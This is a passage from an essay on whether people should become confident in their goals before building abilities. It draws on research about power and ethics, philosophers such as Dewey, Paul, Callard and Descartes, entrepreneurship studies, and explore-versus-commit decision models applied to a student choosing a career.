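Power over other people is useful for many goals, and psychologists have studied whether people who have it refrain from using it. Galinsky, Gruenfeld and Magee (2003), in *From power to action*, ran three experiments. People who held power during a group task chose to draw a card in mock blackjack more often than people who had none. People prompted to think about having power were more likely to do something about an annoying electric fan. In the third experiment, similar prompting made people more likely to act in a social dilemma, where what is best for each person conflicts with what is best for the group. This was true whether acting helped or hurt others.

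This fits Socrates' guess that strong people do more than weak ones. It suggests that people don't simply leave power unused, but it doesn't show that powerful people behave worse.

In *Does power corrupt or enable?* (2012), Katherine DeCelles and her co-authors asked who behaves worse and who behaves better. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Why Power Corrupts*, they measured people's moral identity by asking how important it was to their sense of self to be caring, fair, generous and so on. Some people then wrote about a time they had felt powerful, and others wrote about an ordinary day.

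In the laboratory, 102 undergraduates could each take between zero and ten points from a shared pool of 500. Taking more points improved a student's chance of winning $100 in a lottery. But if they took too many between them, the pool would run out and there would be no lottery, and nobody knew the limit. Students who had written about an ordinary day took about 6.5 points, whatever their moral identity. Among those who had written about feeling powerful, students with a weak moral identity took about 7.5 and students with a strong one took about 5.5.

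DeCelles and her co-authors also surveyed 173 working adults and found a similar pattern. According to Smithsonian Magazine, assertive people with a weak moral identity were more likely than passive ones to say they had cheated their employer in the past week. Among people with a strong moral identity, the assertive ones were less likely to say so. The suggested explanation is that feeling powerful makes people with a strong moral identity notice moral questions more, and the others notice them less.

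If this is right, power is fairly safe with people who care about being good. The magazine concludes that power heightens the ethical tendencies people already have. That seems too confident, because the laboratory result is a difference of about one point in either direction among a hundred students, and nobody seems to have published a direct replication. People who score very highly for moral identity, as an inquisitor might have, can also be wrong about what is good.

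It is also unclear whether writing about power makes people feel powerful. *Does the Sense of Power Influence Reputational Concern?* reports three preregistered studies, whose plans the researchers recorded in advance. In the first two, the standard methods did not significantly change people's sense of power or their concern for their reputation. Lammers and colleagues found that the effects of recalling power, including those on unethical behaviour, depend on how easily the memory comes to mind. They suggest that this may help explain why some replications have failed.

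*The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) combined 106 results from 48 papers, covering 14,871 people, and found no significant overall effect of a temporary feeling of power on whether people help others. We would expect this result if power makes some people kinder and others more selfish by similar amounts, or if the methods used to make people feel powerful do very little to anyone.

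In *Does power corrupt the mind?* (2019), Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues worried that people who had just written about being powerful might guess how the researchers expected them to behave. So they gave some students real power over money, making each a leader who decided what to pay himself and either one or three followers. By default, a leader with one follower got €11 and the follower got €9.50. The leader could give up 50 cents to raise the follower's pay by €1, or take an extra €2.50 and cut the follower's pay by €3. Some leaders had a fourth option, to take €7.50 more than the default and leave the follower with 50 cents.

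Of the 76 leaders with three options, 19 took extra money at their followers' expense. Of the 73 who also had a fourth, more selfish option, 37 did. Sixteen of them chose the fourth option, and 21 chose the milder selfish one, which is about the same share of leaders as in the three-option group. So the fourth option seems to have drawn in leaders who would otherwise have been fair. It may also have made the milder option look modest.

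This is some of the more direct evidence that people use a harmful ability when they have one, but it is fragile. The researchers excluded 14 leaders because their sessions were too small to keep everyone anonymous. When they included these leaders, the effect of the fourth option was no longer significant. They suggest that leaders may be less selfish when they can tell who their followers are. Having three followers instead of one made leaders' moral reasoning less principled but had no direct effect on how selfishly they chose.

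Money seems safer to have than power over others, at least judging by how richer people behave. PsyPost's *Wealthier people are slightly more prosocial according to large meta analysis* reports a correlation of 0.065 between social class and helping others. That is weak, with class accounting for less than half a percent of the variation in helping, and it doesn't show that money makes anyone kinder. *Social Status and Unethical Behavior* describes two preregistered replications of well-known field studies which had suggested that people of high status behave worse. Neither replication found this. So the student's savings probably won't make her behave worse.

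### Which abilities keep

For most people, savings last without practice, and the student won't spend them unless she decides to. First aid skills also last fairly well, though she will need an occasional refresher because she has no reason to use them until someone is hurt. She uses good health and clear writing all the time, but for so many things that they don't tie her to any one goal.

Surgery is harder to keep in reserve. A surgeon who stops operating gets worse at it, so she has to keep practicing, and each year makes the work harder to leave. Persuasion is hard to hold back because a persuasive person uses it whenever she talks to people, and perhaps on herself. People will bring decisions to someone with authority over them whether or not she feels ready. Someone who knows how to make poisons can go decades without using that knowledge, but she can't get rid of it, and misusing it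 once is enough to do harm.

Whether an ability gets used on the wrong goal also depends on the person. Savings are dangerous for a gambler, but a shy student might learn to persuade people and still hardly ever do it.

People can make an ability safer by putting a delay between deciding to use it and using it. In the example of the night out, the student would rather study than go out until Thursday. If she kept her spending money in an account that takes two days to release it, she would have to decide on Wednesday, while she still preferred studying, so she would stay in. Unlike the promise to her cousin, this leaves her free to go out for a reason she already knows about on Wednesday, such as a friend moving abroad. But a delay helps only with goals that tempt her briefly. If she wants the wrong thing from Monday through Friday, she will request the money in time and spend it.

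## Can one find out what to want without first becoming more able?

If the student wants the wrong thing all week, she has to find out that it is wrong. Examining goals takes ability, and people may be able to judge some goals only by getting better at pursuing them. The rule, however, depends on her being able to examine her goals first and build her abilities afterwards.

### How the rule forbids its own means

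To find out whether medicine suits her, the student has to concentrate, weigh evidence, and pay her bus fare to the hospital. If she can't do these things yet, she has to practise or save. But concentration, reasoning and money help with almost any goal, so under the strict version of the rule she can't acquire them until she is confident in hers. The strict rule therefore forbids several obvious answers to Clitophon's complaint that Socrates never told him what to do next.

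The objection has three premises:

1. She ought to become confident in her goals.
2. She can do so only by improving some ability.
3. If she ought to do something, she ought to do whatever is necessary for it.

So she ought to improve an ability before she is confident, which the strict rule says she ought not to do.

A defender of waiting might reply that a person doesn't have to become confident in her goals, only to hold back from becoming more able while she isn't. That is consistent, but some people would then hold back for life. The defender might also reply that the person can already think well enough to find out what to want. That may be true of a seventeen-year-old at a decent school, but it is probably false of someone who works two jobs, comes home too tired to think, and has to save up before she can drop one.

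The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the principle in the last premise Ought Necessity, and philosophers dispute it. Suppose a college can improve its policies only if somebody kills the old don who votes against every change. Most of us would say the college should keep its bad policies. Similarly, if a man could find out whether he wants to be a dictator only by becoming one, he ought to leave the question open. So the objection shows that people may build the abilities that inquiry requires only when those abilities are fairly harmless, like having bus fare.

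Exempting epistemic skills, meaning skills that help a person form accurate beliefs, is difficult because they are hard to tell apart from other skills. When the student asks doctors what they regret, she also learns how to get strangers to confide in her, a skill a fraudster could use to find out who has savings. Classifying skills by her purpose doesn't help much, because her purpose can change. She might learn statistical skills to find out how much good doctors do, then use them in a job designing betting apps.

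Limiting how much ability she builds is more promising. The encyclopedia quotes Joseph Raz's principle that a good reason for doing something gives us reason to follow any one plan that would help us do it, but only one. If a week on a ward would answer the student's question, she doesn't also need a medical degree. Preparation can even defeat its purpose. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, Kenny needs to bake a loaf and a cake, but if he bakes a giant loaf, he will have no flour left for the cake. Similarly, someone might take a demanding job to pay for a year of thinking about her life, and then have no time to think.

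A skill can also change her chance of catching a mistake. Suppose her goal is 50% likely to be right, a wrong goal does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, and she has an 80% chance of catching a mistake in time. With an ability of 0.2, her expected value is −0.08*G*, where *G* is again the gain from a right goal. A statistics course then raises her ability to 0.3. If it does nothing else, her expected value falls to −0.12*G*. If it also raises her chance of catching a mistake to 83%, her expected value stays at about −0.08*G*, and if it raises that chance to 90%, her expected value becomes positive.

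So in this example, getting even slightly better at noticing mistakes makes up for a large increase in ability. The exemption should therefore cover any skill that helps enough with noticing mistakes, whether or not it sounds epistemic. The student will often have to guess which skills these are.

### Dewey and the burning houses

The American philosopher John Dewey thought that people can't finish judging an end before they consider how to reach it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey’s Moral Philosophy* gives the example of a woman walking to a lake who comes to a deep ditch. The only log long enough to cross it is narrow at one end, she has bad balance, and a hungry-looking bear is on the far side. After working out how she would get to the lake, she no longer wants to go.

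Dewey made the point more memorably in *Theory of Valuation* (1939), using Charles Lamb's comic essay *Upon Roast Pig*. In Lamb's story, people have eaten their meat raw for seventy thousand ages when a swineherd's son burns down the family's cottage with some pigs inside. He touches one, scorches his fingers, puts them in his mouth, and tastes roast pork. After that, people keep burning down houses to cook pigs.

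According to Dewey, if the value of an end had nothing to do with the means, there would be nothing absurd about the villagers burning down their houses to roast pork, since they got the pork they wanted. They look foolish only when we consider the houses they lost and the other ways to cook a pig.

In Lamb's story, someone eventually realises that a pig can be roasted without burning down a house, and people start using gridirons. This is awkward for the rule. Suppose a family values a roast pig at 5 and its house at 100. Before the gridiron, the family would be right to conclude, with great confidence, that roast pork isn't worth pursuing. Afterwards that conclusion would be wrong, not because the pork tastes any better but because people have become better at cooking it. In the same way, medicine might not be worth it to the student if she reads so slowly that it would take every evening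 for six years, but it might be if she learned to read faster. She can't settle that question permanently before she improves.

A defender can reply that the rule is about final goals. The family was right all along that roast pork is delicious, and the student may be right that healing people is worth doing for its own sake. Only what they have to give up for these things has changed. Dewey would say that people can't decide what to value separately from what they would give up for it. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, a man shopping for a suit usually cares more about price and durability than style. This time he needs the suit for job interviews, so he has to work out again how much style matters, and he can't do that properly until he sees the actual suits. Many decisions about how to live are like this. The student may know that she values both helping people and seeing her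 family, but not how much of one she would give up for the other until she faces a particular rota.

Dewey's argument seems right, but it shows only that people should think about means before settling on ends. Showing that they should also acquire the means would take a further argument. The woman at the ditch changes her mind without crossing it. She needs to know about logs, bears and her own balance, but she doesn't have to get better at jumping.

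Dewey thought that value judgments are predictions about how a person will like the results of acting on them, so people test them by acting and seeing whether they like the results. Someone who eats ice cream and gets a stomach ache has learned something about whether to value ice cream. Dewey thought ideals are hypotheses too, which people test by living by them. He also thought this testing never ends, because circumstances change and people think of new ways to live. If he is right, a person who waits for complete information before trusting her goals will wait forever, though a defender of the rule can require less than complete information.

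Some values don't seem to need such a test. The philosopher Herbert Marcuse, reviewing Dewey's book, pointed out that nobody meant ideas like the rights of man to be verified by observation. It would be strange to keep slaves for a year to find out whether slavery is wrong. Dewey could answer that people have seen the consequences of slavery many times, so one can learn from their experience. But then a person can often learn about her own goals from other people's experience too, which helps the rule's defender.

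### Values that people learn by living them

But other people's experience may not be enough. Three philosophers have argued, in different ways, that people learn what to value partly by doing things.

Elijah Millgram argues in *Practical Induction* (1997) that people learn what matters in the same way they learn facts, by generalising from particular experiences. The student spends an afternoon helping an old man to eat and finds it unexpectedly satisfying. After something similar happens a week later, she concludes that she cares about looking after people face to face, which she had never thought of as a goal. On this view, her pleasure is evidence that the activity is worth something, rather than the goal itself.

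Millgram argues that people need this kind of learning because they keep ending up in situations that their existing goals don't cover. Someone who could reason only from the goals she already had would be lost in a new job or a new country. This is a good reason to seek out experiences, but many of them require little ability, as when a visitor helps an old man with his lunch. A beginner's experiences may still be a poor sample, though, like the student's first wobbly table.

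In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul considers experiences that can't be sampled at all. She imagines someone who has the chance to become a vampire. The choice is permanent, and no human can know what being a vampire is like. This person's friends who have become vampires say it is wonderful, but becoming vampires has also changed what they like. Paul thinks having a child is similar. It teaches parents something they couldn't have known beforehand, and it may also change what they care about.

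The usual way to make a difficult choice is to estimate how good each outcome would be and how likely it is. Paul argues that someone choosing by what her life would be like can't do this here, because she doesn't yet know what the outcome is like and so can't estimate how good it would be. She may instead have to ask whether she wants to discover who she would become. If Paul is right, the rule requires a kind of confidence that nobody can have before such a choice.

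One reply is that even if the student can't imagine how the choice would turn out for her, she can ask how it turned out for people like her. If most new parents with her temperament and income wish they had waited, that is a reason to wait. Paul objects that leaving the decision to statistics means giving up on deciding from one's own point of view. Perhaps so, but I may not mind that much if the statistics are good, just as I don't mind relying on them to choose a medicine. The student also has reasons that don't depend on what her life would feel like, such as how many patients she could help.

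Paul's examples also give the rule some support. If becoming a doctor changes what the student values, she will probably approve of having become one, so her approval will be little evidence that she chose well. This is an unusually strong form of entrenchment, because the choice changes the person who would have to notice the mistake. Under the modest version of the rule, people should be careful about exactly such commitments. But if nobody can become confident about them beforehand, the rule can't simply be to wait until one is confident, because nobody who followed it would ever have children.

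Agnes Callard thinks people often cross the gap gradually. In *Aspiration* (2018) she discusses people who are trying to care about something more fully than they do now, like a student who takes a music class because she wants to appreciate classical music. The student must already see something in the music to have a reason to go, but she doesn't yet appreciate it so well that she has no need of the class. Callard says such a student acts on a *proleptic* reason, one that anticipates a value she so far grasps only in part. She may need other motives to keep going, such as a good mark or the idea of herself as a cultured person, but she knows these aren't the real point of taking the class.

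Of the three accounts, Callard's is the hardest to reconcile with settling goals before building ability. The student who learns to hear a theme return in a different key gains something to care about that she couldn't have cared about before she had the skill. Millgram's learner can often gather evidence about what to want without becoming good at anything, and Paul's would-be vampire chooses before gathering any.

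Medicine may be partly like music. A good surgeon seems to value things about an operation that a visitor can't see. But a torturer's apprentice could come to appreciate his trade more as he learned it, and a recruit to a cult could feel she understands its teachings better every month. Growing appreciation shows that a person is changing, but she needs some other reason to think she is changing for the better. In the music class, a student can reasonably trust the many people over the centuries who have loved music and don't seem to have been harmed by it.

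### Acting before one has a reason

The organisation theorist James March went further than any of them by recommending that people sometimes act without a good reason. An NYU Stern class handout on his essay *The Technology of Foolishness* lists three beliefs that he thought modern societies take on faith: that people start with goals and choose actions to serve them, that they ought to be consistent, and that they should decide by working out the likely effects of each option rather than by intuition or tradition.

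*Entrepreneurial logics for a technology of foolishness* (Sarasvathy and Dew, 2005) summarises March's view that a rational choice involves two guesses, one about what will happen and one about what the person will want when it does. People have developed many techniques for improving the first guess, including forecasting, statistics and accounting. March wanted techniques for improving the second too, and he called them a technology of foolishness. In *Toward a Technology of Foolishness*, Jacobs and Statler (2021) apply his idea to business planning by having managers develop scenarios through play.

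One of March's suggestions is to treat goals as hypotheses. The student might act for a month as if she wanted to be a potter, even if she doesn't believe it at first, and then see what she thinks. Another is to be playful, by which he meant deliberately suspending the usual demand for reasons for a while, then returning to it. *March and the pursuit of organizational intelligence* (2020) concludes from his whole career that organisations need both orderly reasoning and sensible foolishness, because their goals are unstable and inconsistent.

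A hypothesis is useful only if it can fail, and March and Levitt observed that people often reinterpret failure as success. So the student should decide before her month of pottery what would count against her hypothesis, which might include finding a reason to skip most of her sessions.

March's advice is also much safer for pottery than for surgery or war. Someone who acts before having a reason should choose something she can stop. March's idea of play already suggests this, because play is temporary. On this reading, he disagrees with the strict version of the rule but hardly at all with the modest one.

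### Founders who began with what they had

Saras Sarasvathy, who studies entrepreneurs, concluded that many of the successful company founders she studied began with their means, such as their skills, money and contacts, and asked what they could make of them. She called this effectuation, and she called the opposite approach, fixing a goal and then looking for means, causation. A cook using effectuation would make a meal from what is in the cupboard instead of following a recipe. Sarasvathy based her conclusion on recordings of 27 experienced founders thinking aloud about an imaginary business. Their companies were worth between $200 million and $6.5 billion, according to the University of Oslo's *What is effectuation*. *Effectuation Background*, from a website that promotes the theory, reports that 65% of the founders used effectual reasoning 75% of the time.

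Dew, Read and colleagues (2009), in *Effectual versus predictive logics in entrepreneurial decision-making*, compared the 27 founders with 37 business students. Each founder had taken at least one company public and had stayed with one for more than ten years. The founders had started an average of 7.3 companies each, while 87% of the students had never started one. Everyone received a description of the same product, a game about entrepreneurship called Venturing, and had to find a market for it. They thought aloud as they worked, so that the researchers could study their reasoning as it happened rather than as they remembered it later. A coder who didn't know the hypotheses then classified what they said.

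| What people did | 27 founders | 37 students |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested a group of customers not in the materials | 12 | 2 |
| Raised costs or the money available | 24 | 16 |
| Total mentions of costs or available money | 108 | 27 |

About half of the founders also said they didn't believe the market research, compared with two or three of the students. One founder would have tried to sell the product before making it. The founders didn't seem to be relying on hunches, since both groups mentioned gut feeling very rarely.

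The founders clearly thought differently from the students, but it is much less clear that they let their means decide their goals. The researchers measured this by counting how often people drew on personal experience, and people who have founded seven companies have more of it to draw on. The task included no surprises, so the researchers could not observe whether the founders would change their aims in response to one. Everyone also started with the same product to sell, which settled much of what to aim for.

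Dew and colleagues acknowledge that the students were much younger than the founders and that their courses had trained them to start with a goal and a forecast, so the study may partly show what business schools teach. In *Microfoundations for New Market Creation* (2018), they repeated the exercise with experienced executives and again found that the founders reasoned differently. That makes inexperience in business a less likely explanation.

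It doesn't help with how they chose the founders, who came from lists of successful entrepreneurs and award winners. In *Lean Hypotheses and Effectual Commitments* (2024), Sarasvathy describes the original sample as representative of expert entrepreneurs, and it may well be. But to learn whether starting from one's means works, we would also need to hear from people who did so and went bankrupt. Talking about an imaginary company may also differ from running a real one. SSES Learning Lab's *Stop Asking Entrepreneurs* describes a later study that uses decision tests, on the grounds that asking entrepreneurs how they think mostly produces stories.

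Arend, Sarooghi and Burkemper (2015), in *Effectuation as Ineffectual*, assessed effectuation against general criteria for theories and thought it needed much more work. *Response to Arend* (2017) objects that this is a positivist attack on a pragmatist theory. Roughly, the critics wanted claims that researchers can test, while the defenders wanted ideas that entrepreneurs can use. For our purposes the critics have the stronger case, because our question is whether people who begin from their means end up with better goals.

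According to Perry (2012), Sarasvathy argued that effectual reasoning matters most in the early, uncertain stages of a company, and that founders move towards ordinary planning as things become more predictable. She did not claim that goals should always come last. The founders were flexible about what to sell and to whom, but throughout they had the broader goal of building a company that lasted. A founder who discovers that schools will pay more than shops has learned a better way to make a profit, but may never have asked whether profit was worth wanting.

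The study only modestly supports acting first. It suggests that some very successful people are comfortable starting before they know exactly where they are going, which weakens the claim that clear goals must always come first.

### Trying something without becoming powerful at it

A defender of the rule can accept much of this and still distinguish trying a pursuit from becoming powerful at it. The student can spend a week on a ward, an evening a week in a workshop, or a month imagining life as a potter. She will gain a little ability each time, but not enough to do much damage. The modest version of the rule allows these trials, and so does the version that puts settling goals first, because the trials are a way of settling them.

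She can learn a lot from even a short trial if it resembles the real work. Suppose she starts out 50% sure that medicine suits her. If it does, she will enjoy 80% of her days on the ward, and if it doesn't, only 40%. After five days, of which she enjoys four, she should be about 84% sure. But if following doctors around is quite unlike being one, the two figures might be 60% and 50%, and after the same five days she should be only about 62% sure. She could stay longer, but a more informative trial might be better, such as helping with the paperwork on a night shift.

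The entrepreneurs sensibly limited such trials by asking what they could afford to lose rather than how much they might gain. Dew and colleagues give the example of someone who decides to put a small part of her savings and two years of her life into a project because she thinks it is worth that much, whatever it pays. This kind of limit works well for money but less well for time, since two years is long enough for entrenchment. It also doesn't limit how far the project changes what she wants.

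The defender can add that people could find many of their mistakes without trying anything. The student can ask herself whether she would still want to be a doctor if nobody ever knew. If not, she may be after her parents' approval. She can notice that her wish to be an emergency surgeon conflicts with her wish to be home every evening. She can also read about what the job involves, just as the woman at the ditch could look at the bear. None of this requires more ability than she already has, and it takes her an afternoon.

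Someone can learn through reflection that two of her goals conflict without learning which to give up. She also can't discover a value she has never encountered by reflecting, just as nobody would have come up with crackling by thinking about raw pork. If she reflects for years without trying anything, she will probably get better at describing the goals she started with.

I think the defender's reply succeeds for most of the student's choices, because she can learn a lot from thinking and small trials before she has to commit. It is weakest where the value appears only with mastery, as Callard thinks it does in music. After a term of violin lessons, a beginner may know that she dislikes the sound she makes but have almost no idea whether she would love playing quartets. If she is curious, she might as well carry on, since getting better at the violin does little harm.

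Power over other people is a harder case, because small trials are also unlike the real thing but mistakes can be terrible. Someone who has run a school club has learned whether she enjoys chairing meetings, but much less about what she would do if nobody could vote her out.

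## How confident is confident enough, and what does waiting cost?

A week on a ward might make the student 84% sure that medicine suits her, but no number of weeks will make her certain. If she must be confident before she builds ability, she needs a standard for when she can stop checking. She may commit to a mistake if she sets it too low, or never start if she sets it too high.

### Descartes in the forest

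René Descartes described a similar problem in *Discourse on the Method* (1637). He wanted to give up every opinion he could doubt and start again from firmer ground, but he still had to decide how to act in the meantime. So he adopted a provisional moral code, which he compared to the place a man stays while his house is pulled down and rebuilt.

The first was to obey the laws and customs of his country, keep his religion, and otherwise follow the most moderate opinions of the most sensible people around him. One of his reasons for moderation works even for someone who has no idea which opinion is right. Suppose the right answer lies on a scale from 0 to 10. Someone who picks 5 is at most 5 away from it, but someone who picks 0 could be 10 away. Descartes also counted any promise that gives up some of one's freedom as extreme, because he hoped his judgement would improve and didn't want to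 be tied to something he no longer approved of. This is close to the modest version of the rule.

But a person can only be moderate compared with the people around him. Among slave owners, the moderate opinion may be that one should treat slaves kindly. Descartes knew that custom and example shape people's opinions far more than knowledge does. He followed his neighbours' opinions largely because he had to live with them.

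Descartes's second maxim was to act firmly once he had chosen, even if the choice was doubtful. He thought travellers lost in a forest should keep walking in one direction, chosen by chance if necessary, rather than wander about or stay where they are. They should change direction only for a good reason. They may not get where they wanted to go, but they will probably end up somewhere better than the middle of a forest.

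Arithmetic supports him. If the edge of the forest is 10 kilometres away in every direction, a traveller who walks straight gets out after 10 kilometres. One who picks a new random direction after every kilometre would walk about 100 kilometres on average before getting out.

The example assumes that nearly anywhere outside the forest is better than the middle. If there are cliffs on one side, the travellers may do better to stay put and call for help. The assumption is reasonable for a student choosing between medicine and dentistry, but not for a general choosing which neighbouring country to invade.

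Descartes also says that once he has adopted an opinion, he should act as if it were certain. This helps people who change their minds every week, and he says it spared him a lot of regret. But someone who does this may stop looking for signs that he is wrong. Descartes had some protection against this because he kept doubting his opinions in private and avoided vows.

The third maxim was to change his desires rather than the world. This makes waiting easier, since someone who wants only what he can already get loses little by not becoming more capable. But it can also keep people from noticing what they lose by waiting. For example, a student afraid of the entrance exam might persuade herself that she never wanted to be a doctor.

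Finally, Descartes considered other occupations and decided to keep his own, which was training his reason. He set aside hours to practise his method on mathematical problems, so he was building an ability while he suspended judgement. The strict version of the rule forbids doing both at once. He spent nine years travelling and practising and, by his own account, had still not reached a settled judgement by the end.

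In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) includes a principle of postponement in his account of a rational plan of life. Under this principle, a plan should leave choices open until the relevant facts are clearer, other things being equal. But other things are often not equal. Medical schools have deadlines, and a student who turns down a place this year may lose it to someone else. To apply the principle, she has to compare what she would learn by waiting with what she would lose.

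### What another month of looking is worth

Suppose the student can either go into medicine or take a job she already knows well, worth 0 to her. Medicine is worth 10 if it suits her and −10 if it doesn't, and she is 70% sure that it does. If she has to decide now, she should choose medicine, which is worth 7 − 3, or 4, on average. If she could first find out for certain whether it suits her, she would choose it only when it did, and her average would rise to 7. Finding out is therefore worth 3 to her, and she shouldn't give up more than that to do it.

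She can't learn the truth with certainty, but she might spend a month trying the work. Suppose each month of trying it has an 80% chance of giving her the right answer, independently of the other months.

| Months of trial before deciding | Average value of her choice | Gain from the last month |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | |
| 1 | 5.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 5.64 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 5.96 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 6.27 | 0.31 |
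| Unlimited | 7.00 | |

If each month's delay lowers the value of her choice by 0.5, a third month isn't worth planning for. She can do better still by checking her results after each month. After one good month she is 90% sure. A bad second month would take her back to 70%, and she would still choose medicine, so a second month can't change her decision by itself. After one bad month she is only 37% sure and would turn medicine down, but a good second month would change her mind, so trying a second month is worth about 1.7 to her.

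So the student is confident enough if nothing she could find out with reasonable effort would change what she does. Bye gives a practical version of this test in *How much career exploration is enough?* If you have learned nothing that changes your estimates for several weeks, and don't expect to soon, you should probably commit for a set period, even if you aren't confident that your choice is the best one. Bye suggests reconsidering about once a year. This advice seems sensible as long as the person has been looking in the right places, because the student's estimates would also stop changing if she talked only to her parents.

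The calculation changes when mistakes are very harmful. Suppose someone is deciding whether to lead a political movement. Leading it is worth 10 if its aims are right and −90 if they are wrong, and she is again 70% sure they are right. If she has to decide now, she should refuse. A month of study that goes well makes her just over the 90% sure she needs to be to break even, so planning to study for one month raises her average payoff by only 0.2. Two good months make her 97% sure, and planning to study for two months raises her average payoff by 3.4.

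If each month of delay loses 0.5 in value, one month of study isn't worth it but two are. Someone who stopped as soon as a month of study didn't seem worthwhile would never start. So when a mistake could be terrible, people should expect to investigate for longer, and shouldn't be put off if they learn little at first. This supports the rule in the cases where it is most plausible.

### Choosing while still learning

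In these examples the student finishes looking before she chooses, but she could also choose something and keep looking. Mathematicians study this as a bandit problem, named after slot machines. Someone chooses repeatedly among options of unknown worth and learns about each one only by choosing it.

*When should you settle in your career?*, from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes a slot machine with two arms. One pays $2, and the other is equally likely to pay $0 or $3. If you can pull only once, you should take the $2, because the other arm averages $1.50. If you can pull many times, you should try the uncertain arm first and switch to the safe one if you get nothing.

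This assumes that the uncertain arm pays the same every time. With two pulls, trying the uncertain arm first and playing safe are both worth $4 on average. With three, trying the uncertain arm first is worth $6.50 and playing safe is worth $6. With forty, they are worth $99 and $80. A young person therefore has more reason to try uncertain things than an old one does.

In harder versions, each payment varies, so you learn little from a single pull. *On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies* (Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore, 2016) gives the example of a company with two website layouts. The profit each time it shows a layout varies randomly around that layout's average. Many companies test both layouts for a while and then show the more profitable one for the rest of the month. The paper compares this with continuing to choose between the layouts as results come in.

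They measure regret, which is how much less the company earns on average than it would have earned by always showing the better layout. Let *T* be the number of showings and Δ the difference between the two averages, measured against the random variation in a single showing. When *T* is large, the regret of a good strategy is roughly

*C* × log(*T*)/Δ,

where the number *C* depends on the type of strategy.

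| Strategy | *C* if the company knows Δ | *C* if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Test each layout a fixed number of times, then commit | 4 | No sensible way to set the number |
| Test both until the evidence is strong enough, then commit | 1 | 4 |
| Keep choosing between them throughout | 1/2 | 2 |

So in the long run, exploring and then committing has at least twice the regret of mixing the two. Suppose Δ is 0.2, the company doesn't know it, and there are 10,000 showings. The formula gives a regret of about 184 for exploring and then committing, and about 92 for mixing. Choosing layouts at random throughout would have a regret of 1,000.

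One reason is that a layout can do well during the test and worse afterward, and a company that has committed to it can't switch back. Another is that a company using a mixed strategy learns about the better layout while profiting from it. Once it knows that layout's average well, it is unsure only about the other one. A company that tests both equally often is unsure about both, so it has to show the worse one about twice as often to reach the same confidence.

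Their mixed strategy for an unknown Δ gives each layout a score made up of its average so far and a bonus for uncertainty. If the company has shown a layout *n* times, the bonus is

√((2/*n*) × log(*T*/*n*)).

Suppose there will be 1,000 showings. The first layout has averaged 0.5 over 100 showings, so its score is about 0.71. The second has averaged 0.1 over only four, but its large bonus gives it a score of 1.76, so the company shows it next. If the second layout still averages 0.1 after 40 showings, its score is about 0.50, and the company goes back to the first. The company tries the doubtful layout less and less often, without ever declaring itself confident.

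The result depends on what counts as exploring, because the proof requires the company to show the layouts alternately during its test. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) also points out that without such a condition, one could call a mixed strategy "exploration" and let it run forever. The advantage of mixing may also shrink when there are more options. If one option is best and nine others are equally bad, the losses from a well-designed test are at most about a third larger than those from mixing. Garivier and colleagues conjecture that they are still nearly twice as large when two options are far better than all the rest, which is roughly the student's position if she is torn between medicine and furniture-making.

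### How far choosing a goal is like this

The student's career may be too short for the result to matter much. Garivier and colleagues ran simulations with a Δ of 0.2, repeating each about 400,000 times. Testing and then committing did very well when there were few showings. The other strategies began to beat it only when *T*Δ² was much larger than 10, which for this Δ means well over 250 showings. If the student learns something new about her work every term, a forty-year career gives her about 120 chances to choose, so she might lose nothing by trying things for a few years and then settling.

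In the bandit problem, you also lose nothing by switching, and using one option doesn't make it better or the others worse. A doctor who tries carpentry for a term loses income and perhaps her post, and she will be unskilled at first. 80,000 Hours notes that a common solution to bandit problems, choosing at random a tenth of the time, would work badly for careers because people lose so much by switching. It still recommends considering a "wildcard", something outside your normal experience, because the best option may be one you have never thought of.

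A more serious difference is that the company never doubts that it wants profit. Each showing gives it a number, and a higher number is better. The student may see how many patients she helped, how tired she was and how proud her parents were, and still not know how much each should count. She may also need years of practice to see some of what medicine is worth. So the result helps her more with choosing a pursuit that serves a final goal than with choosing the final goal itself.

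The result does count against waiting passively. Every strategy in the comparison shows a layout to the first visitor, and a company that waited until it was confident to show either one would earn and learn nothing. But the result is no reason to rush into something dangerous, because showing a visitor the worse layout costs the company a little money and hurts nobody.

People can get some of the benefit of mixing without constantly changing jobs. A doctor can keep a workbench in her garage, or work four days a week and spend the fifth on something else. She still has evidence about the option she didn't choose, and if she loses interest in medicine at forty, she won't be starting from nothing.

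The secretary problem seems to give an exact length of time to explore. In it, a boss interviews candidates one at a time and has to accept or reject each on the spot. To have the best chance of hiring the best one, he should reject the first 37% and then take the next who is better than all of them. A student who followed this rule over a forty-year career would spend nearly fifteen years trying things.

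80,000 Hours warns against taking the figure literally. People can often return to a career they have left, but the boss can never go back to a candidate he has rejected, so people have reason to explore for longer. They also usually know something about their options beforehand, unlike the boss, which is a reason to explore for less time. Finally, the boss cares only about getting the very best candidate, while the student would probably be happy with the second-best career out of a hundred.

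### What late starters gain and lose

There is some evidence that people do well to try several things before they settle. In a meta-analysis by Barth, Güllich and Zibung (2022), cited by 80,000 Hours, athletes who specialised early did better as juniors. But those who did better as adults had tended to start their main sport later, reach milestones later, and practise other sports more. A coach who judges children by junior results may therefore favour the wrong training.

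*Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (Liu and colleagues, 2021), which 80,000 Hours also cites, found that runs of unusually good work were associated with exploring and then focusing, but not with either alone. This seems to favour the two-stage approach that does worse in the long-run bandit problem. But it is only a correlation, and people may focus because they have found something that works. The people in the study were also working while they explored. An artist who tries four styles gets better at painting in the meantime, so the study doesn't support putting off practice altogether.

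Both studies measure success at a goal, but neither can show whether the goal was worth having. A study described by 80,000 Hours comes a little closer. The economist Steven Levitt recruited tens of thousands of people who were deeply unsure about a major change, such as leaving a job or a relationship. He told those who remained undecided to flip a coin, and 22,500 did. Two and six months later, he asked them whether they had made the change and how happy they were. Those who had made an important change gained 2.2 points on a ten-point happiness scale.

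80,000 Hours concludes that people who are undecided about quitting should probably quit. The study behind this advice used a coin toss to push some people towards a change, which makes it better evidence than a comparison of people who chose to quit with people who chose to stay. But participants could ignore the coin, and six months is a short time in a career. The study also left out people who never doubted their path, so it doesn't show how many of them should have doubted it.

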